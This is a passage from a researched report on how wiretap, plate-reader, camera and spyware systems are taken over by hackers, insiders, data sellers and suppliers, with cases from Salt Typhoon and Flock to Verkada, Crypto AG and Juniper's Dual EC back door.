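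EPIC and officials disagree about how much that equipment contributed to the hack. EPIC maintains that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that the law had forced carriers to build. Officials told reporters that the press was wrong to focus on the wiretap system, which was "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. The FBI official added that the system was not necessarily how the hackers got in. At two of the companies, forensic analysis showed that they explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system.

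That evidence comes from two companies out of dozens, and the officials who offered it work for agencies that depend on wiretaps. Still, it is more specific than anything the critics have produced. It also counts against an early guess by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. In *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024), he inferred from the newspaper's wording that the hackers had attacked an intermediary between the government and the carriers. In at least those two cases, they were already inside the carrier's own network.

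It is less clear what the hackers did once they reached the wiretap equipment. They could have read it to learn whom the police and the FBI were monitoring, or used it to start their own taps, as the Athens intruders did. Nextgov/FCW has reported that access to the intercept systems allowed the hackers to target the calls of major political figures, including Donald Trump and JD Vance during their election campaign. The joint statement lists the compromised communications separately from the copied court-order data and does not say that the hackers used the wiretap equipment to obtain those communications. The public evidence shows that they saw part of the intercept system's contents, but does not prove that they controlled it.

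Just seeing what a wiretap system holds would be valuable to an intruder. CALEA equipment is also used to carry out some orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government monitor foreign powers and their agents. The FBI official would not say whether the hackers had reached data from such orders. If they had, China could have learned which of its agents the Americans had identified.

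Reports of the hackers' reach vary widely. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* states that China could monitor virtually every phone call and listen at will. Officials said the hackers took a huge number of call records but obtained the content of calls and texts only from a select group, which earlier press reports put at about 150 people. Both accounts can be true if the first describes what the hackers could have done and the second what investigators know they did. But many of the breached systems had no proper logging, according to Nextgov/FCW, so investigators may have no way to find out what else the hackers did.

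The FBI's figures had grown by February 2026, when Michael Machtinger, a senior cyber intelligence official at the bureau, said the hackers had stolen information directly from "well over a million Americans". He presumed that China would keep it permanently and combine it with everything else it steals (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*, 2026). The bureau now dates the intrusions to at least 2019, about five years before the public heard of them.

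Machtinger also estimated that the campaign had affected more than 80 countries and called the threat "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). Nobody has publicly confirmed that the hackers are out of American networks. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, believes they are still inside, and says some agencies disagree but have not shown him why. Senator Maria Cantwell said in February that Verizon and AT&T were blocking the release of documents about the breach. Those documents might settle some of these questions.

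### The FBI's own systems

Police also have to store what the phone companies deliver, and that store is itself a target. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on one of its networks. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network, but IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* notes that the bureau has not officially confirmed that name.

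The FBI told Congress in a notice that the system was unclassified and held personal information about people under investigation and data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers a phone calls and the numbers that call it, but not the conversations. Two people familiar with the matter said the breach exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*.

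The intruders got in by "leveraging a commercial Internet Service Provider's vendor infrastructure", according to the notice quoted in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), and an FBI spokesperson confirmed that the access came through a third party. A company that supplied the FBI's supplier therefore had a connection that led to a list of surveillance targets. Fox News reported that the affected systems were in the Virgin Islands and not at headquarters, so a small office can evidently hold data as sensitive as a large one.

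On 23 March senior Justice Department officials concluded that the breach was a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which governs how agencies handle such intrusions. That finding requires the government to inform Congress. It reflects the breach's severity and does not identify who was responsible. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, and some outlets have since treated it as fact, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it independently and the FBI named nobody in its public statements.

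John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign intelligence service with the numbers would learn which contacts to drop and whether one of its agents had been exposed. If an agent's number was not on the list, the service would have some reason to keep using that agent.

The public accounts describe intruders who could see the data, but none reports that they started or stopped any surveillance. It is possible that they did, because Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the affected networks as ones the bureau uses to manage wiretaps, and the FBI has not publicly addressed the question. The bureau did better than Vodafone at detection, since its staff noticed unusual log entries, while Vodafone found its intruders only because their software had a fault.

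A second FBI system, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), may have been breached in November 2026. The NCIC is a database rather than a wiretap system, and police across the country use it to check for outstanding warrants, fugitives, missing people and stolen property. CNN reported the suspected breach on 20 November, and an anonymous source confirmed to the Associated Press that the FBI was investigating, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026) cites sources who date the attack to the day before CNN's report.

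Four days after CNN's report, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed an active investigation. He would not say who was behind the hack or what they had obtained (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). Some reports call this the bureau's second breach in recent months, after criminals attacked its recruitment site in September. Counting the February intrusion, it would be at least the third of the year.

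*Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that nobody outside the investigation knows whether the intruders copied, changed or disrupted any records. Changing records would be the most dangerous outcome, and it would count as capture, whereas copying them would only be theft. A former FBI official warned that attackers could threaten the accuracy of what officers read during an encounter. An officer may let a wanted person drive away if someone has deleted the warrant, or arrest an innocent person if someone has added a false one.

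### Can anyone make built-in access safe?

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, opposed proposals to guarantee governments access to encrypted data and messages. It argued that access built for the state widens the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder can try to get in. The fifteen included Schneier, as well as Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who had both written about Athens in 2007. Spinellis noted at the time, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, their conclusion that intercept functions built into a network become inviting targets for abuse. Bellovin also stressed the importance of logging and sound procedure.

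Schneier wrote in 2024 that the technical capability "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys". A wiretap has to work on any customer without the customer noticing. Both properties are as useful to an intruder as to the police.

The FBI's answer is what it calls "responsibly managed" encryption, in which a technology company would protect its customers' messages but remain able to produce a readable copy when a court orders it to. Because the company would hold the means of access, the government would have no key of its own to lose. The Intercept (2024) notes that it is unclear which existing products, if any, the FBI has in mind.

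The known failures give that answer some support. Machtinger says that Salt Typhoon got in through basic weaknesses rather than the sophisticated, previously unknown flaws that states sometimes use. Vodafone kept its logs for only five days and lost its backups. A defender of lawful access can reasonably say that these were failures of management. On this view, a company could keep its logs for longer, separate the wiretap equipment from the rest of its network, and record every tap in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

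But phone companies have had a long time to do this, and a safeguard that works in theory won't protect anyone if companies have little reason to pay for it. CALEA was 30 years old when the public learned of Salt Typhoon, and the hackers still reached the equipment at some of the world's largest carriers. In January 2025 the US telecoms regulator ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks, then reversed the ruling that November, according to Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025).

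Athens is the critics' strongest example. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap product and had no screen for using it, but the copying function was already in its switches, and the intruders used it for their operation. People that skilled might have written a copying function themselves, but they would have had more code to write and hide, and an error in the code they did write exposed them.

Salt Typhoon supports the critics' case less than EPIC suggests. Carriers keep call records to bill their customers, so the hackers could have stolen a great many of them even if CALEA had never existed. The wiretap equipment also exposed whom the government was watching, which no billing system records. The FBI breach in February exposed the same kind of information from the agency's side. That breach is little guide to how carriers should build their networks, but it weakens any proposal that relies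 on an agency to keep the results of surveillance secret. The NCIC breach is relevant to the dispute only if investigators find that the intruders came in through an intercept system.

None of this can show that safe access is impossible, because intercept systems that were never captured go unreported, as do those captured without anyone noticing. Researchers would need to know how many there are of each, and no one has those numbers.

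Phone networks also differ from encrypted messaging in that a phone company can already hear its customers' calls, so lawful intercept organises an existing ability. A service with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, would have to create that ability. One critic quoted by The Intercept argued that an FBI unable to protect its wiretap system could not protect a master key to every iPhone. The bureau could reply that its proposal leaves the access with companies, but companies also ran the equipment that Salt Typhoon entered.

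In December 2024, Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters that "encryption is your friend", which was awkward for the FBI, as one of its officials on the same call was still arguing for managed encryption. End-to-end encryption would have kept the eavesdroppers in Athens from hearing what the prime minister said, but it would not have hidden whom he called. It also would not have protected the people whose numbers were in the FBI's files.

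## How do insiders and unofficial partners gain control without breaking in?

Salt Typhoon's hackers had to get into a phone network before they could use anything in it. An employee with a working login can already run searches, including for someone without access. Some employees do this for money, others because a boss wants it or as a favour to a colleague at another agency. In other cases, a sharing setting lets outsiders in without anyone inside meaning to help.

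### A month of sightings for $200

In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered a Telegram advertisement that offered access to Moscow's facial recognition cameras. The city had launched the network that January, and in theory only law enforcement officers could use it, according to ID Tech Wire's *Pay-for-Play Service Offers Unregulated Access*. Kuznetsova sent the seller 16,000 roubles, about $200, and a photograph of herself. Two days later she received a list of every Moscow address where cameras had spotted her over the previous month, her lawyers told the journalist Umberto Bacchi.

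In this trade, which Russians call *probiv*, an official or company employee looks up somebody's records for a fee. The buyer usually has to supply a name or number, but here a photograph was enough. A stalker could therefore have ordered the same report on a woman whose name he didn't know.

The seller may not have been a police officer. Officers received access to the camera data through web links that they could easily pass on, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Expands Facial Recognition Despite Privacy Concerns* (2020). Moscow investigators opened a criminal case over the alleged sale of facial recognition data by two law enforcement officials. Even if the allegation is true, those two might not account for all the sales, since Roskomsvoboda documented at least seven cases that year in which someone had offered Moscow residents' data for sale online.

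Kuznetsova chose the target and paid somebody to search for it, so she got more than a copy of old data. She briefly directed a police system without logging in to it. A customer who paid every month could have followed a person indefinitely.

The evidence from China covers more institutions but is less specific. It comes mainly from SpyCloud, an American company that tracks stolen data and sells protection against its misuse. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025), a sponsored podcast, SpyCloud's researchers said that Chinese data sellers rely much more than Russian- or English-speaking criminals on lasting access to the source of the data, often through an insider. One of the researchers, Aurora Johnson, says in TechNadu's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives* that the sellers include corrupt staff at banks, telephone companies and public security bureaus (China's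 police authorities). The victims are mostly Chinese citizens.

Jessica Lyons, reporting on the same research for The Register, links the trade to state surveillance. Beijing makes companies store user information in case the authorities want it, and employees with access to it have a financial incentive to sell it. How much they sell is unknown. A Chinese news outlet put the market at more than 150 billion yuan, roughly $21 billion, but SpyCloud could not find the source of the estimate. Kuznetsova's single purchase is easier to check, because she could compare the list with where she had been.

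### The files at Telecom Italia

In 2006 it emerged that security staff at Telecom Italia and Pirelli had compiled secret files on politicians, bankers, industrialists, business rivals, journalists and the footballer Christian Vieri. Telecom Italia was Italy's former state telephone monopoly, and Pirelli, a tyre maker, effectively controlled it at the time.

According to one reconstruction, by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, three childhood friends pooled what each could find out and drew on the resources of the phone company and the state. Giuliano Tavaroli ran security at the phone company, Telecom, Marco Mancini was a senior officer in military intelligence, and Emanuele Cipriani was a private investigator. Cipriani called the reconstruction false and said he would not be the scapegoat. The courts later cleared Mancini.

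The extent to which the group used phone taps is disputed. Some accounts say it tapped more than 5,000 people. According to the text published by the Italian foundation Astrid (2006), Telecom told a parliamentary committee in October 2006 that it only connected the lines prosecutors wanted monitored to numbers they supplied. It also said the leaks then in the news were transcripts made by the police. This statement responds to a charge about leaks of court-ordered taps. Even without taps, a phone company's staff can learn a great deal from its billing records.

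The courts also had to decide who had commissioned the files. Telecom and Pirelli had paid Cipriani €20 million, and prosecutors argued that he and others had embezzled it, which would have made the companies victims of their own security staff. In May 2010 the Milan judge Mariolina Panasiti rejected that charge. Italy's highest court upheld her decision the following year, accepting that the money had paid for work requested by the heads of the company. Panasiti wrote that both companies knew what was going on, and that the spying tended to benefit whoever controlled the company at the time rather than the company itself. She cleared Mancini partly on the merits, but also because state secrecy blocked the case and the time limit for some charges had expired.

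Other charges went to trial, and about seven years after the investigation began, a Milan court convicted seven people, Blitz Quotidiano reports. Marco Bernardini, who had worked in domestic intelligence, was sentenced to seven and a half years and Cipriani to five and a half. Tavaroli had already accepted four years and two months in a plea deal. The court ordered the defendants and the companies to pay €12 million in compensation to the people spied on. But it also treated Telecom as a victim and provisionally awarded it €10 million from the defendants.

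These rulings are easier to reconcile if the executives who asked for the files had no right to ask than if the company is treated as a single person who either approved the spying or didn't. A phone company's owners may direct its security department, but the law does not let them use it to investigate their rivals' private lives. The work therefore remained outside the authorised chain of command even though the order came from the top, which probably made it harder for junior staff to refuse.

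### Three ways into Washington's plate readers

The best-documented American case involved no payment. Washington State bars its police from using local resources for civil immigration enforcement, which means finding and deporting people rather than prosecuting crimes. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights suspected that Flock's licence-plate readers were undermining this rule, and asked 48 police agencies for their records. They published the results in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).

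Flock gives each agency a report listing the organisations it shares its cameras with, and another listing the searches that outsiders have made. The researchers compared the two, as an auditor can with a phone company's two lists of taps. They found three kinds of access:

- **Front door.** At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.
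- **Back door.** At least ten police departments had not explicitly given the Border Patrol access, but its agents searched their data between May and August 2025. The agents used Flock accounts, so this was not a back door in the engineer's sense of a hidden flaw.
- **Side door.** Local officers ran searches for federal agencies that had no access of their own. On 23 May 2025 a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office searched 89 networks twice and gave the reason as "ICE", the initials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

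The study counts 17 agencies whose data the Border Patrol searched. They are six of the eight "front door" agencies, the ten "back door" departments, and the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, which had not yet disclosed its sharing settings. The count leaves out the other two "front door" agencies, which did not release their search reports. The true number could well be higher, because several agencies refused to release their reports. The city of Sedro-Woolley said it had never run such reports, "therefore no records exist".

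Side-door searches, which officers run on behalf of federal agents, are the hardest to count because the researchers could identify them only when the officer had typed a revealing reason. Officers across the country ran thousands of searches of Washington data for reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE". According to a local blog cited in the study, federal agents emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask officers to run Flock searches for them, and officers from several agencies in western Washington did so.

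The reasons the Border Patrol gave for its searches ranged from "immigration" to "narcotics trafficking" and "targeting". The researchers had not confirmed that the searches served immigration enforcement, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*, a reprint of a Seattle Times report. Some may have been for criminal cases in which local police could lawfully help.

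### How police shared data without knowing it

The back door most likely resulted from two separate decisions. Police agencies made the first when they turned on National Lookup, a Flock feature that an agency enables by ticking one box. The agency can then search the cameras of every other agency that has done the same, and they can search its cameras. Senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote to Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, that 75% of the company's police customers had joined. They had a strong reason to join, since an agency that doesn't share can't use the feature.

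Flock made the second decision when it gave several federal agencies accounts in a trial programme. One was Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, which could also use National Lookup. The agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and Flock was telling its customers at the time that it had no relationship with that department. Flock later told Wyden's office that this statement was wrong and blamed "internal miscommunication". A police chief who had ticked the box could therefore have believed, based on what Flock said, that immigration agents were not among the users.

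The records released to the university did not show which departments had ticked the box, so this remains an inference. But it fits the response of police in Renton and Auburn, who switched National Lookup off after the researchers contacted them. Renton's sharing report had listed 91 organisations whose cameras it could use, while its search records showed searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

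Flock told Wyden that Customs and Border Protection had made only about 200 searches during the trial, but the university found thousands in the local records. The figures may be compatible, because one nationwide search leaves an entry in the records of every network it covers.

The study's categories, including the "front door", describe what an agency's settings allowed, which is not always what the people in charge had decided. Auburn and Lakewood are among the eight agencies whose settings showed direct sharing with the Border Patrol, yet police in both cities said they had not given it permission and had not known of its searches. They may have denied it to protect themselves, or someone in the department may have accepted a sharing request without telling the chief.

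### Flock's reply and the changes since

Flock said the study contained many inaccuracies and that the researchers had not contacted it. According to Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), every customer has "complete control" over sharing, and the company never shares a customer's data without the customer's knowledge or permission. Flock also said it had removed federal agencies from National Lookup months earlier and had introduced filters that block searches containing certain terms, such as those related to immigration, where state law forbids such searches.

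The claim of complete control conflicts with what Langley had written two months earlier in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), where he conceded that Flock had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" for federal users. He announced that the company had paused its federal trials and would label federal users as a separate category. By then, an Illinois audit had found that Customs and Border Protection had accessed that state's data as well, according to AP's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies among investigation concerns*.

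The Californian city of Mountain View later made a more serious accusation against Flock. Its police had designed their system with the company so that no agency could search it without approval from the police chief or someone the chief had chosen. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock nevertheless turned on nationwide searching for the city's first camera without the police's knowledge. Federal users, including an air force base and a firearms enforcement office, accessed its data between August and November 2024. A statewide setting also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to Californian agencies that the chief had not approved, until the police found it in January 2026. Flock had kept no records for the 2024 period, so it couldn't tell the city whether those searches had produced any plate data. ABC7's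 *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* reports that the city then suspended its cameras.

The Washington State Legislature responded with *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect on 30 March. Police may now give direct access to their plate readers only to other state and local agencies that the law authorises. Using the readers for immigration enforcement is illegal, and deliberately running a search for an unauthorised purpose is a gross misdemeanour. Suppliers must turn off sharing with unauthorised bodies by default.

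The law also forbids a supplier to change sharing permissions "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. The word "or" could weaken that rule, since a company might argue that it can announce the change by email without getting consent. Parts of the scheme are not yet in place. The state attorney general has until July 2027 to publish model policies, and police agencies have until December 2027 to adopt their own.

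Besides using plate readers, federal agencies could also find the same drivers through the state licensing department's database, which shows who owns a car. They had searched it thousands of times, and the department suspended the accounts of 14 agencies in 2025. In January 2026 the university's researchers reported that state driver data had led to immigration arrests (Axios, *Driver data used for immigration arrests, UW reveals*, 2026).

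Under nationwide changes due by January 2027, each Flock customer will be able to choose the types of offence for which outsiders may search its cameras, so a city could allow murder inquiries and refuse immigration cases, according to ABC11's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union dismissed most of the changes as "retreads" of inadequate safeguards. A class action reported on 3 December 2026 alleges that Flock illegally let federal and out-of-state police search Californian data, according to Richards's *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (2026).

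### When nobody can say who is authorised

Mountain View is easy to classify if the city's account is right. A written policy named the person who could admit outsiders, and that person had not admitted the federal users. They may have searched in good faith, but they were outside the chain of command. The sale in Moscow is just as clear, because nobody had the authority to sell a search. The university's researchers consider the Yakima search for ICE "almost certainly" illegal, since the officer used a local system to help with work that state law puts off limits.

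For other searches, no such rule exists. On 9 May 2025 a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched plate readers across the country, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Prosser and Yakima, Washington, where state law protects abortion. The user had a valid account, and the software allowed the search. Washington had no law on the use of plate readers at the time. Flock says it knows of no credible case in which its technology was used to prosecute a woman over reproductive healthcare, although later reporting showed that the Texas authorities had considered charges.

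This is not capture if neither the law nor the department's policy specifies who may admit a Texan officer, and for what purpose, even though the people of Prosser would probably have objected. Capture requires an authorised chain of command for someone to bypass, and without such rules access depends only on a tick box. The fault then lies with the legislators and police chiefs who left the question open. It is a serious fault because a hostile user can exploit the same ambiguity. An officer accused of running a search for a friend at another agency can truthfully point out that thousands of strangers had permission to run it themselves.

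The 2026 law removes much of this ambiguity in Washington. Elsewhere, a city can start by writing down who may approve outside access and then checking that the software's settings match.

### Why a valid account gets through

Firewalls, passwords and encryption are designed to keep out people who have no account. Once a user has logged in, the software checks whether the account has permission for the requested search. If it does, the system decrypts and delivers the data. None of these steps can establish whether the purpose of the search is lawful, because only the user knows that purpose.

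A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, stops a thief who has only the password, but it does much less against a willing accomplice, who can read out the code as well as share the password. Wyden writes that in several cases local police gave their Flock passwords to federal agents, who used them for immigration searches.

When the officer runs the search personally, there may be nothing unusual to detect. The officer logs in from their usual computer during their normal shift, and the search looks like hundreds of others. The record includes the officer's name, but it includes the person who wanted the information only if the officer chooses to mention them.

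Flock's word filters have the same weakness, because they depend on users to describe forbidden searches honestly. Wyden cites 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months. In more than 14% of them, or about 1.6 million, the stated reason was just "investigation", with no case number. A filter for the word "immigration" would allow all of these searches.

The case codes that Flock will soon require should be harder to evade. An officer doing a favour for ICE will have no local case for the search and will have to enter the number of an unrelated one. A supervisor could check that number, but supervisors may not do so.

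An agency can also limit how much each account can reach. The university found only three agencies, Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County, with no documented searches by the Border Patrol or by other police on behalf of immigration authorities. All three appeared to restrict access to agencies within Washington, according to the university. This suggests that such limits help, but doesn't prove it. Kittitas County's search report covered only one month, and its sharing report did list organisations from outside the state. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state organisations, but the Border Patrol still searched their cameras. Such limits would not have helped Kuznetsova, because the person who sold her movements needed only one city's cameras.

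## What control can a manufacturer or supplier keep?

Few buyers can run a modern surveillance system without its maker's help, so suppliers commonly keep some access after the sale. An agency can close the account of an officer who sells searches, but it often cannot close the supplier's accounts and may not know how many there are. Using this access at the customer's request is ordinary maintenance, but it is covert capture when the supplier, or someone who has taken over the supplier's access, uses it for a purpose the customer has not approved.

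### Five ways back in

A support account lets the supplier's technicians see what the customer sees and fix problems such as a dark picture or a failed search. Anyone else who gets hold of the account can watch, search and change settings as if they were the customer.

Cloud hosting saves the buyer the cost of running servers, which matters most to small organisations. The supplier stores the recordings and often analyses them, so someone who controls its servers may be able to read or alter the recordings without accessing a camera. Hunt.io found that Dahua's cloud service also gave an outsider a way to reach the cameras.

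Software updates repair flaws, but they also replace the program that runs the camera. Whoever can issue an update could use it to see through the camera, direct it, falsify its output or blind it. They could also send an altered update to a single customer and leave everyone else's cameras normal.

A licence check confirms that the customer has paid. If the product stops working without a valid licence, someone who controls the supplier's licence records can shut off a customer's surveillance system by marking the bill as unpaid, and the customer would probably assume it was an accounting mistake. The supplier also learns from each check that a device is switched on and which network it is using.

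The fifth channel is parts made by other companies. Suppliers buy chips, connection software and AI models from specialists because this is cheaper than making everything themselves. A part's access depends on its place in the product, and the buyer may never learn who made it. Because suppliers rely on outside parts, the flaws that Marrapese found in 2019 affected dozens of camera brands. Tampering is even harder to recognise in an AI model, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone can read.

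### One account for every customer

Verkada, a Californian company, sells cameras that store video in the cloud. Customers watch the video and manage the cameras through a web platform called Command, which also sends the cameras settings, commands and new firmware. Between 2019 and 2021 the company sold more than 240,000 cameras, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024).

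On 8 March 2021 hackers got into a Verkada support server that a configuration error had exposed to the internet. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, they found an administrator's login there and used it to enter the web interface that let support staff act as a customer's user. The Justice Department describes this as a "Super Admin" account. *Security camera hack exposes dangers of mass surveillance* (O'Brien and Bajak, 2021) reports that the hackers were a small group who wanted to draw attention to mass surveillance. They looked at patients in psychiatric hospitals, prisoners in their cells and young children at play.

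According to the Justice Department, the hackers could reach more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada estimates that they accessed at most 4,530 through the support interface. The two figures are compatible because the first counts every camera the account could open, whether or not the hackers opened it. Some coverage confused them. SecurityInfoWatch's *FTC fines Verkada for $2.9M for violating CAN-SPAM Act*, for instance, reported that a hacker had accessed footage from over 150,000 cameras. The larger number is the better measure of the danger of such an account, since a more patient intruder could have opened the rest.

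The account also gave the hackers access to People Analytics, a feature of Verkada's analysis software that could filter pictures of people by gender or clothing colour and search them by face. The hackers ran 15 of these searches in five organisations, by Verkada's count. They also sent commands directly to 25 cameras. Verkada describes the commands as basic reconnaissance and found no sign that the hackers had left a back door.

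One of the customers was Cloudflare, which sells internet security. Cloudflare's *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* dates the first unauthorised access to the company's cameras to 14:51 on 8 March. A reporter contacted Cloudflare 27 hours later. Verkada also learned of the breach from the media, after the hackers had reported themselves. Verkada's logs held too little information to show how much live video the hackers had watched.

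In an earlier intrusion, in December 2020, somebody took over an old server that Verkada had used to build firmware. Verkada did not notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon's security staff flagged it. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges only that the intruder used the server to attack other internet addresses. But the intrusion could have been worse, because someone with control of a build server could add hidden code to an update before the supplier sends it out. Verkada's logs were so poor that a forensic firm could not establish whether the intruder had read or copied anything on the server.

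The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), referred the case to the Justice Department, and Verkada settled in 2024. The settlement requires a comprehensive security programme with outside audits. It also includes a $2.95 million penalty for unlawful marketing emails, which many headlines wrongly linked to the breach. The settlement did not resolve whether the hackers took scrambled copies of customers' passwords. The government alleges that they did, but Verkada found no evidence that they had reached where it stored those copies.

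### Remote access to a government's spyware

Verkada's customers knew that their video was on someone else's servers, but governments that buy phone spyware usually install the system on their own premises and expect that the seller can't see into it. Sellers encourage this belief. NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, for example, told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2023 that it "is not privy to the data collected". Keeping the seller out protects the government's secrets, and it may also protect the company from liability when a customer spies on a journalist.

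Leaked files from a competitor, Intellexa, cast doubt on that separation. Intellexa makes Predator, which can read encrypted messages on a phone and turn on its microphone. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses a training video for support staff, recorded in mid-2023. The instructor uses TeamViewer, a commercial program for controlling a computer remotely, to connect to a customer's system code-named EAGLE_2. When a staff member asks whether this is a test environment, the instructor says it is a live customer.

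The instructor goes through the system's logs for about half an hour. They include a record of a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, with the target's internet address and the phone's software version. Nothing in the video indicates that the customer had approved the connection. The TeamViewer window lists at least ten apparent customers by code name. The list is alphabetical and stops at F, so there were probably more.

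At one point in the video, another window shows the login page of what Amnesty International identifies as the customer's control panel, which an operator uses to choose targets and read what the spyware has collected. The user name was already filled in, so someone had probably logged in from that computer before. Amnesty concludes that Intellexa's staff had privileged access to the network holding the targets' photos and messages. The video, as Amnesty describes it, supports that conclusion but does not show an employee reading a victim's messages or choosing a target. Amnesty also cautions that the evidence does not establish such access for every customer or at all times.

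The session was probably not a one-off. Intellexa bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty found seven likely customers when it mapped Predator's servers that September.

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz, one of the outlets behind the investigation, asked Intellexa whether it had access to customers' systems, whether customers had approved that access and whether anything limited it. A lawyer for the company's founder, Tal Dilian, replied on 3 December 2025 that Dilian was not guilty of any crime and had never run a "cyber system" in Greece or any other country. The lawyer did not answer the three questions. Amnesty wrote to the company again on 27 January 2026 and had received no response when it published *Angola* (2026), a report on the hacking of a journalist there.

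### When the supplier belongs to someone else

A customer worried about a supplier's access can ask about it, but the supplier may have a hidden owner. Foreign intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold machines for encrypting official messages. More than 100 countries bought them, according to Swissinfo. The machines were meant to keep surveillance out, but their buyers, like a city buying cameras, could not see who controlled the manufacturer.

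The main facts about Crypto AG are no longer in serious doubt. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation) investigated the case in 2020 and published its findings as *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). American intelligence had been using the company since the 1950s with its Swedish owner's consent, and bought it in 1970 jointly with West Germany's foreign intelligence service. The Germans left at the end of 1993. Crypto AG exported both "strong" machines and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic amount of work. The delegation relied partly on an internal American history of the operation. It judged the history authentic, despite some errors about Switzerland, and found supporting evidence in the Swiss intelligence service's files.

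Swiss investigators had two chances to uncover this, and both show how hard it is to do from outside. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build flaws into machines for export. The army's communications experts wanted to test a suspect machine but could not borrow one until 1982, when a neighbouring country lent them one. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor refute the claim, and had found only that the machine's circuits did not match the user documentation.

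The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had imprisoned one of Crypto AG's sales engineers, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two reported alleged tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, but admitted in their final report, in May 1995, that they could not identify the true owners.

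Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned the company, but it told the police that it had no indication that foreign services were behind it. It had decided to collect technical details of the weak machines so that it could read their traffic too, and it later did so with American consent. The original owners had built the weakness for their own use, but others who learned of it could also use it.

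### A back door with its lock changed

Somebody appears to have taken over such a weakness in devices made by the American company Juniper Networks, without the owner's consent. Juniper's NetScreen devices are firewalls that also encrypt traffic, for example between two offices of the same organisation. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorised code" in their software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), reconstructed what happened by taking apart dozens of versions of the software.

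Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2008 Juniper began using a generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and the government had made a standard. Dual EC works with two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s, that changes at every step. The device multiplies Q by s to get its output, and P by s to get the next s.

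Someone who sees the output, sQ, normally cannot work out sP. But a person who knows a number d such that P = dQ can multiply the output by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

That gives them the next secret number, from which they can compute everything the generator produces from then on. The device leaves out a small part of each output, so they also have to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer does easily. As far as anyone has publicly shown, the generator is safe from people who don't know d. The number d therefore works as the key to a back door, and whoever picks Q can pick it so that they know d.

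Juniper used its own Q and said that a second generator scrambled the output anyway. But a programming error introduced in the same 2008 release prevented the second generator from ever running. The device also sends a number unencrypted at the start of each connection. That release lengthened the number from 20 bytes to 32, and an eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes for the attack.

In 2012 someone changed Juniper's source code, replacing Q with a different point and adjusting the self-test to match. Juniper distributed the altered software to customers in official releases until December 2015. To check that replacing Q was enough for an attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted their test connections to it.

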